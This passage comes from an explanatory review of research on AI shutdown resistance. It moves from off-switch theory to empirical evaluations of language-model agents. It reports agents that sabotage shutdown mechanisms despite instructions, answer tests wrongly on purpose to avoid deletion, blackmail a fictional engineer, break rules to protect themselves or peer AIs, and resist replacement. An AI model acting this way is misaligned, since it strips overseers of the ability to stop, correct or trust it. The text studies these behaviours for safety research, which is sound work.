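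Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. Suppose the warehouse robot could recharge for free and sort another 100 parcels. A robot trained to choose its length of life at random would recharge only half the time, even if it could then sort another 1,000. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers haven't tested this yet. They also concede that a neutral agent might still build other agents that resist shutdown. They reply that exact copies would be neutral too, and that people would probably notice what the agent was doing, because a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide it.

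### Would it help to leave the agent out of its own rollouts?

A robot that never simulates its own shutdown has no reason to prevent it. Cullen and colleagues report that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible. This would work for the warehouse robot, which would then value sorting first at 10 and blocking at 9.

However, removing the whole self-model to get rid of one prediction would do more harm than good. The robot would walk badly and, like the Mars rover with the dualistic planner, ignore damage to its own computer.

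A robot that ignores its shutdown also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the cable to the switch lies across the robot's route, and driving around it reduces deliveries by a tenth of a parcel. A robot that never expects a press drives over the cable and breaks it. So does a robot with utility indifference, since it acts as if nobody will press the switch. The robot that is 90% sure of its instructions would give up as many as 2.7 parcels to keep the switch working, provided the operator makes no mistakes. It must predict its own shutdown to do this, because the switch is useful only if somebody may press it.

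Shutdown is also harder to leave out when the agent is a language model, because its training text includes accounts of people switching off computers. Even if designers left the off switch out of its planning software, the model could still mention shutdown when it reasons in words.

### Avoiding falls without avoiding the switch

Designers can instead keep the self-model and treat falls and shutdown differently. Suppose a shortcut across a wet floor would let the warehouse robot sort 11 parcels instead of 10, but with a 20% chance of falling before it has sorted any. The shortcut yields an average of 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 parcels, which is fewer than 10, so the robot should go around. It should still leave its shutdown switch alone.

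Langlois and Everitt explain how one agent could learn the right behavior in both of their grid worlds. For the off switch, the agent should apply Q-learning to the action it carried out. For the whisky, it should apply Q-learning to the action it chose, so that it treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid them. This works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice at that moment and not on its whole policy. Designers could try something similar with an agent like DreamerV3 by giving recorded falls a continue flag of 0 and recorded shutdowns a flag of 1. With utility indifference, they would compensate the robot for a press but not for a fall.

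Whether a neutral robot avoids a fall depends on what counts as the end of its life. If a fall counts as a shutdown, it is another early ending, and the robot has almost no reason to avoid it. If a fallen robot counts as running until somebody switches it off, the fall lowers its score without changing its length of life. The robot then compares scores of 8.8 and 10 and goes around.

An agent can therefore avoid falls and still be neutral about its off switch, at least in theory. This no longer holds if one event leads to the other. Suppose the operator presses the switch whenever the robot starts to fall. With utility indifference, the robot then receives the value it would have expected without a press. That value is 11 parcels, because the robot sorts all 11 whenever it doesn't fall. The shortcut across the wet floor is now worth 11, so the robot takes it. Labelled data have the same weakness.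 If many recorded shutdowns come just after a fall and carry a flag of 1, the model may learn that falls don't end the episode. To prevent this, designers would have to label these cases as falls rather than as shutdowns.

Langlois and Everitt tested the whisky and the off switch in separate simulated environments, so an experiment combining them is still needed. A robot's designers can at least check whether an episode ended because the robot fell or because someone pressed its off switch. A language model has learned about crashes and deliberate shutdowns from the same unlabeled text, so researchers have to test whether it treats them differently.

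## What shutdown tests on language-model agents measure

A language-model agent is a language model that can operate tools, such as a command line or a customer database, by writing text. Unlike DreamerV3, it usually has no separate world model whose rollouts an engineer can inspect, and it computes no explicit return when it chooses an action. If it simulates the future at all, it does so mainly in text. It has also learned from a lot of writing about death and machines that resist shutdown.

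*Shutdown evaluations* test what an agent does when it faces shutdown, replacement or restriction. A language-model agent that resists may be trying to finish its task, or its instructions may not make its priorities clear. It may also be imitating a character from its training text. Or it may give its own ending a negative value, which would be anticipatory aversion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one feature of the situation and see whether the resistance changes.

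### How often agents resist

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one of the broadest tests, *SurvAIval*, in 2026. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, pass its work to a replacement or report its own mistakes. A second language model rates how far the agent goes to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the person needs, and a fixed rule checks the record of tool calls to see whether that outcome happened. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

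These rates count an agent as self-preserving even if it protests and then complies, or hands the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those episodes it handed the decision back, which some operators might prefer. Still, in 70% of all self-preserving episodes, the person did not get the outcome they needed. Agents resisted most often when the person wanted them to give up access or computing power (69%), although this would have left them running. The rate for accepting shutdown was near the middle of the nine types of decision.

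In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) report higher rates in a narrower setting. In more than 100,000 trials, they gave 13 models a simple task that a shutdown mechanism could interrupt. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *ShutdownMod*, which inserted a request to stop into recordings of ordinary programming work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded sessions between real developers and a coding agent. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on one of the benchmarks.

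The three studies differ in their models, their tasks and what they count as resistance, so combining their rates would not show a general tendency. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 earlier studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it exists but has significant weaknesses. None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

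### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research (Schlatter and colleagues) first reported an experiment in which a model solves a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model receives a message that asking for the next problem will shut it down before it can finish. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once, over about 1,000 runs in each condition.

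| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the maths is finished | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. These results fit an agent that doesn't know which of two instructions to put first. The fourth condition, the only one that concerns the agent's own fate, made no difference.

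A small aversion could still have gone unnoticed. An agent that slightly disvalued its own ending would still comply if it gave more weight to a clear instruction, and even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The warning about being wiped would have been more informative in the second condition, where the model was less certain to comply. Schlatter and colleagues tried something similar and, according to *SurvAIval*, found that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already showed it.

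Schlatter and colleagues also found that stronger instructions reduced resistance in most models but didn't eliminate it. Part of the disagreement comes from wording. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its version of the experiment, they worked less well than DeepMind's own instructions. Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though that is where an agent's basic rules normally go.

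In the comments under the DeepMind post, one reader objected that a clear instruction only outweighs the model's reasons for resisting shutdown. The model may still have inferred that shutdown would stop it from finishing the task, and may act on this whenever no instruction forbids it. One of the researchers replied that this reasoning concerns a task the model has just received, and is no evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Both are describing instrumental avoidance, like that of Omohundro's chess robot. They disagree about how common it will become as models plan over longer periods, and an experiment with a short list of maths problems can't settle that.

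*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the task matters. It tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut, and changed one condition at a time. Agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. When the official procedure could no longer succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that its own existence was at stake had no comparable effect. But only some of the shortcuts would have kept the agent running, so the threat gave it no extra reason to take the others.

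The reasons that agents gave in *ShutdownMod* also suggest that they resisted in order to finish the task. In 12% to 26% of refusals, depending on the data set, the agent put the task ahead of the request, and in others it mentioned that the work was nearly finished. One agent took a budget warning that told it to stop as a reason to hurry. In all three data sets, agents resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. The cancellation explains this better than the message's failure to mention termination, because "Stop now, please" doesn't mention termination either, and it produced the most resistance in the developers' sessions.

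An agent may also doubt that a shutdown request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues gave agents a way to check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. With this check, Qwen's rate on the harder benchmark was 11.7%, down from 47.5% in earlier runs without it, and Claude Fable 5's was 0%, down from 23%. Ignoring a request can be correct. When the researchers hid false shutdown requests in files the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Doubt doesn't explain every refusal, because 61% of the refusals in the developers' sessions came after the agent had confirmed the signature.

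### Changing what happens to the agent

The best evidence that some agents respond to their own fate comes from 12 hand-written scenarios in *SurvAIval*. In the original scenarios, every condition favours resistance. For example, the agent faces permanent deletion and its replacement will probably fail. Agents prevented the outcome that the person needed in 24% of these episodes. *SurvAIval* then tests several versions of each scenario, each with one condition relaxed. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points. The last two columns count all self-preserving episodes in which the agent mainly cited its own fate (initially 10%) or its task (initially 12%).

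| Change to the scenario | Outcome prevented | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction instead of deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| The work can go on without the agent | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The person asks for each check in turn | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The person puts people's safety first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| An outsider will review the agent's actions | −4 | 0 | −3 |

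Replacing deletion with restriction cut the share of prevented outcomes from 24% to 12%. The drop came only from cases in which agents cited their own fate. Ensuring the work would be safe without the agent reduced only the cases in which agents cited the task. Neither unclear instructions nor an unfinished task would easily produce this pattern. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but here the stated reasons changed along with the behaviour.

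The 12 scenarios require the agent to carry out the step that would harm it, so an agent that fails to take that step for any reason counts as having prevented the outcome. When the step was going to happen by default, agents objected more but prevented it less often (16%). The effect of deletion varied between models. Restriction lowered the share of prevented outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but had almost no effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

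*SurvAIval* also uses matched pairs of scenarios, which ask for the same decision but differ in whether the agent itself is at risk. On a short knowledge test, agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. In another pair, agents decide which services qualify for protection from a budget cut. They broke the eligibility rule to protect an ordinary tool in 64% of episodes and to protect themselves in 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the ordinary tool for comparison, the 51% would have looked like concern for the agent's own survival.

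Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, removed the unfinished task. They showed a model the test scores of an installed AI system and of a possible replacement that was slightly better on average. The model had to recommend one of them, first in the role of the installed system and then in the role of the replacement. The researchers counted how often it recommended the system whose role it was playing both times. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models did so more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

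A model that answered at random would favour itself both times in 25% of scenarios and decide against itself both times in another 25%. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never decided against themselves both times. They also asked models to judge the same scores from an outsider's position. These verdicts agreed more with the replacement's than with the installed system's, so the difference came mainly from the installed system's tendency to reject replacement.

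This result can't come from an unfinished task, but it may come from playing a role, since a model can argue for the side it is assigned without caring about the outcome. For one Qwen model, the rate fell from 77% to 68% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the installed system, and to 32% when the prompt included an instruction to accept replacement. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment. In a comparison with real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

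If the strong hypothesis is right and simulating oneself is enough to produce avoidance, a model's bias should grow when it reasons for longer, because it has more room to think through its own replacement. In gpt-oss-20b, the bias fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot. But longer reasoning may also help a model recognise the test, and Migliarini and colleagues could not rule this out.

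Resistance to shutdown can change even when the agent's own prospects presumably stay the same. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about their own shutdown, with or without information about another AI system. The information raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) also reports stronger self-preservation when a peer is present. All eight models in that study protected the peer too, at rates of up to 99%, without being told to. An agent that cared only about its own shutdown would have no reason to do this unless it expected the peer to help it later.

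Masumori and Ikegami tested a more explicit conflict between task and survival in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They placed language models in a simulated world where agents gather energy and die when it runs out. Each agent had to fetch treasure from the north. In some runs the path was safe, and in others it crossed poison. They told the agents that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Compliance fell from 100% on the safe path to 33% on the poisoned one for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

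All of these rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from only six runs. The compliant agents got about 7 squares north on average, compared with about 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died before they reached the treasure. If so, turning back was no worse for the task than going on. An agent that cared only about the treasure could do either, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents that turned back valued their own survival.

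In another test, two agents were about to run out of energy, and either could kill the other to take what it had left. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, the rate dropped to 17%. They suggest that the original behaviour may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But the rules and the predicted death were the same in both versions, so the difference more likely comes from the kind of story the prompt implied.

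### What the models have read

Researchers can test the influence of such stories by changing the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only what the text said about AI. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, each with one acceptable option and one harmful option, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving someone. The last column covers questions from textbooks, for which the researchers wrote no matching training documents.

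| Training text | Harmful choices | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and much of it remained after later training in following instructions. Random guessing would produce the harmful choice half the time, so 45% isn't evidence of a strong tendency to misbehave. Tice and colleagues did not report results for shutdown separately. Their experiment shows that text about AI can influence choices of this general kind, but not how much of the resistance in *SurvAIval* comes from such text.

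Anthropic found a similar influence in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

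Training examples also reduced misbehaviour more when they included the AI's ethical reasons. Thousands of examples that just showed the AI behaving well in similar situations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while examples that included its reasons lowered it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user who faced a dilemma, rather than facing one itself.

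The same method can make a model more self-preserving. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on single answers that argued for keeping it running, then tested it in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Training on answers that explained at length, in the first person, why it mattered that the model keep running produced the strongest self-preservation. A weaker version left out the first-person stake but still recommended keeping the model on, so the comparison tests the effect of the amount and kind of reasoning, not whether reasoning was present.

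This training comes close to changing a valuation without changing the prediction, since it gave the model reasons to continue rather than practice at foreseeing shutdown. But de la Fuente and Conmy did not measure how well the model predicted shutdown. Training on the answers, which another model had written, also lowered the model's score on a science test, so it changed more than one valuation.

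A valuation can also appear without direct training. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on text in which an AI claims to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a desire for lasting memory, neither of which the text had mentioned. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1. Plausibly, the models had learned from other writing what people expect a conscious machine to want.

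Imitation and valuation can therefore occur together. A model may learn from novels to give its own ending a negative value, and then apply that value to endings that no novel describes. Or it may only reproduce a familiar scene. When a situation resembles that scene but the model predicts that it will come to no harm, a model that has learned the value should stop resisting, while one that only reproduces the scene should still resist.

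### Whether the model foresaw its own ending

None of these tests shows that the model predicted its own harm before it acted. Most of them supply the prediction. Masumori and Ikegami tell the model in its instructions that the poison is fatal, and in the hand-written scenarios of *SurvAIval* the agent learns from a tool what the requested step will do to it. The tests measure how a model responds to this information, not whether it would have worked out the consequence itself.

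An appendix to *SurvAIval* that examines the written reasoning of three models comes closest to a check. One model, gpt-oss-120b, mentioned its own survival in 4% of episodes when it faced restriction and in 45% to 67% under every other condition. All three models preserved themselves much more often when their reasoning mentioned survival without dismissing it as a reason (59% to 73%) than when it dismissed it (14% to 20%). We would expect this difference if behaviour depended on how the models valued survival, and not only on what they predicted.

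The link between an agent's written reasoning about its deletion and its resistance is still only a correlation, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determines a model's actions. The researchers read the reasoning but did not change it. They could test whether it affects resistance by removing the sentences about deletion, letting the model continue from there and seeing whether it still resists.

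Many models also flagged that the situation might not be real. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B called the episode a probable test in 95% and 98% of cases, but showed self-preservation in 29% and 48%. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply under the original instructions. If a model treats a deletion as staged, its reasoning about the deletion may be a prediction about a character rather than itself.

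*ShutdownMod* doesn't test anticipation either, because the agent responds only after the shutdown request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a request would count as fully compliant. The knowledge test in *SurvAIval* comes closer to testing anticipation, since the agent can prevent its deletion before anyone orders it, but there too the agent learns the consequence from the scenario.

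In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) proposes a measure of anticipation for simple grid-world agents. Some of these agents had survival as their goal, while others needed to survive to collect rewards. A separate model turned recordings of their behaviour into a statistical summary, which distinguished the two types perfectly in the main experiment. Another measure compares how much the summary changes before and after a disturbance such as a threatened shutdown. But the recordings include the agents' rewards, and the method does not examine the agents' internal workings. It also wrongly flagged 40% of one group of control agents, so it is far from ready for language models.

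### What to vary in a world-model agent

An agent with an explicit world model is easier to test than a language-model agent, because an experimenter can set its rewards, edit its predictions and see the effect of each change. For the warehouse robot with ten steps left, blocking the way to its switch is worth 9 parcels and sorting first is worth 5.5, so blocking is better by 3.5 parcels.

Suppose a second robot has the same goal but also subtracts 4 whenever it predicts its own shutdown, whatever happens to the parcels. If this robot sorts first, the operator presses the switch half the time, so the advantage of blocking rises by 2. Both robots block the switch, so an observer can't tell them apart. The table shows how the advantage changes when the experimenter varies the reward, the planning horizon, whose ending the robot predicts, and whether the task survives the shutdown.

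| Experiment | Advantage of blocking, parcels only | Advantage of blocking, with a cost for its own shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Subtract 2 from the reward for every step the robot is on | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| Plan only two steps ahead | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Plan only one step ahead | −1 | −1 |
| The switch stops the conveyor belt, not the robot | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Another robot sorts the remaining parcels | −1 | 1 |

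Adding a constant offset c to the reward for every step changes the advantage of blocking to 3.5 + 4.5c + 0.5k, where k is the robot's cost for its own shutdown. The first robot stops blocking when c falls below about −0.78, and the second when it falls below about −1.22. An experimenter can therefore estimate k by lowering c until the robot stops blocking. A test with a single offset might only detect survival bias or termination bias.

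To test the effect of the planning horizon, the experimenter has to shorten it to one step and remove the critic's estimate of what comes after the rollout. Neither robot's rollout then reaches the shutdown, so both should sort. If one still blocks, it must be following a habit from earlier training.

If the switch stops the conveyor belt instead of the robot, the robot stays on but has nothing to sort. The loss of parcels is the same as before, so the first robot blocks the switch exactly as much as it did to protect itself. Only the second robot has a stronger reason to protect itself than to protect the belt.

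Another test varies whether the task continues after shutdown. If a replacement takes over and the goal counts parcels that anyone sorts, shutdown doesn't lower the first robot's count, so it stops blocking shutdown. The second robot keeps blocking. This is the most useful of the tests because the two robots make opposite choices even with a full planning horizon. It requires a goal that still counts parcels sorted after the robot is off.

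With the replacement from the last test still in place, the experimenter can also edit the second robot's world model so that it predicts the robot will stay on after someone presses the switch. If the robot then stops blocking, its earlier choice depended on the predicted shutdown. The strong hypothesis predicts that the first robot will behave like the second because its rollouts include its own shutdown, even though nobody gave it a penalty for being shut down.

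Researchers can't shift a language-model agent's per-step reward in the same way, but they can vary the other conditions in the text of a scenario. In one *SurvAIval* scenario, the agent faces deletion but the work can go on without it. Agents still prevented the deletion in about 16% of episodes, and they cited their own fate as often as before. *SurvAIval* changed only one condition at a time, so it did not test a scenario in which the work can go on and the agent is restricted rather than deleted. If the remaining resistance comes from the agent's concern for its own fate, it should mostly disappear in that scenario.
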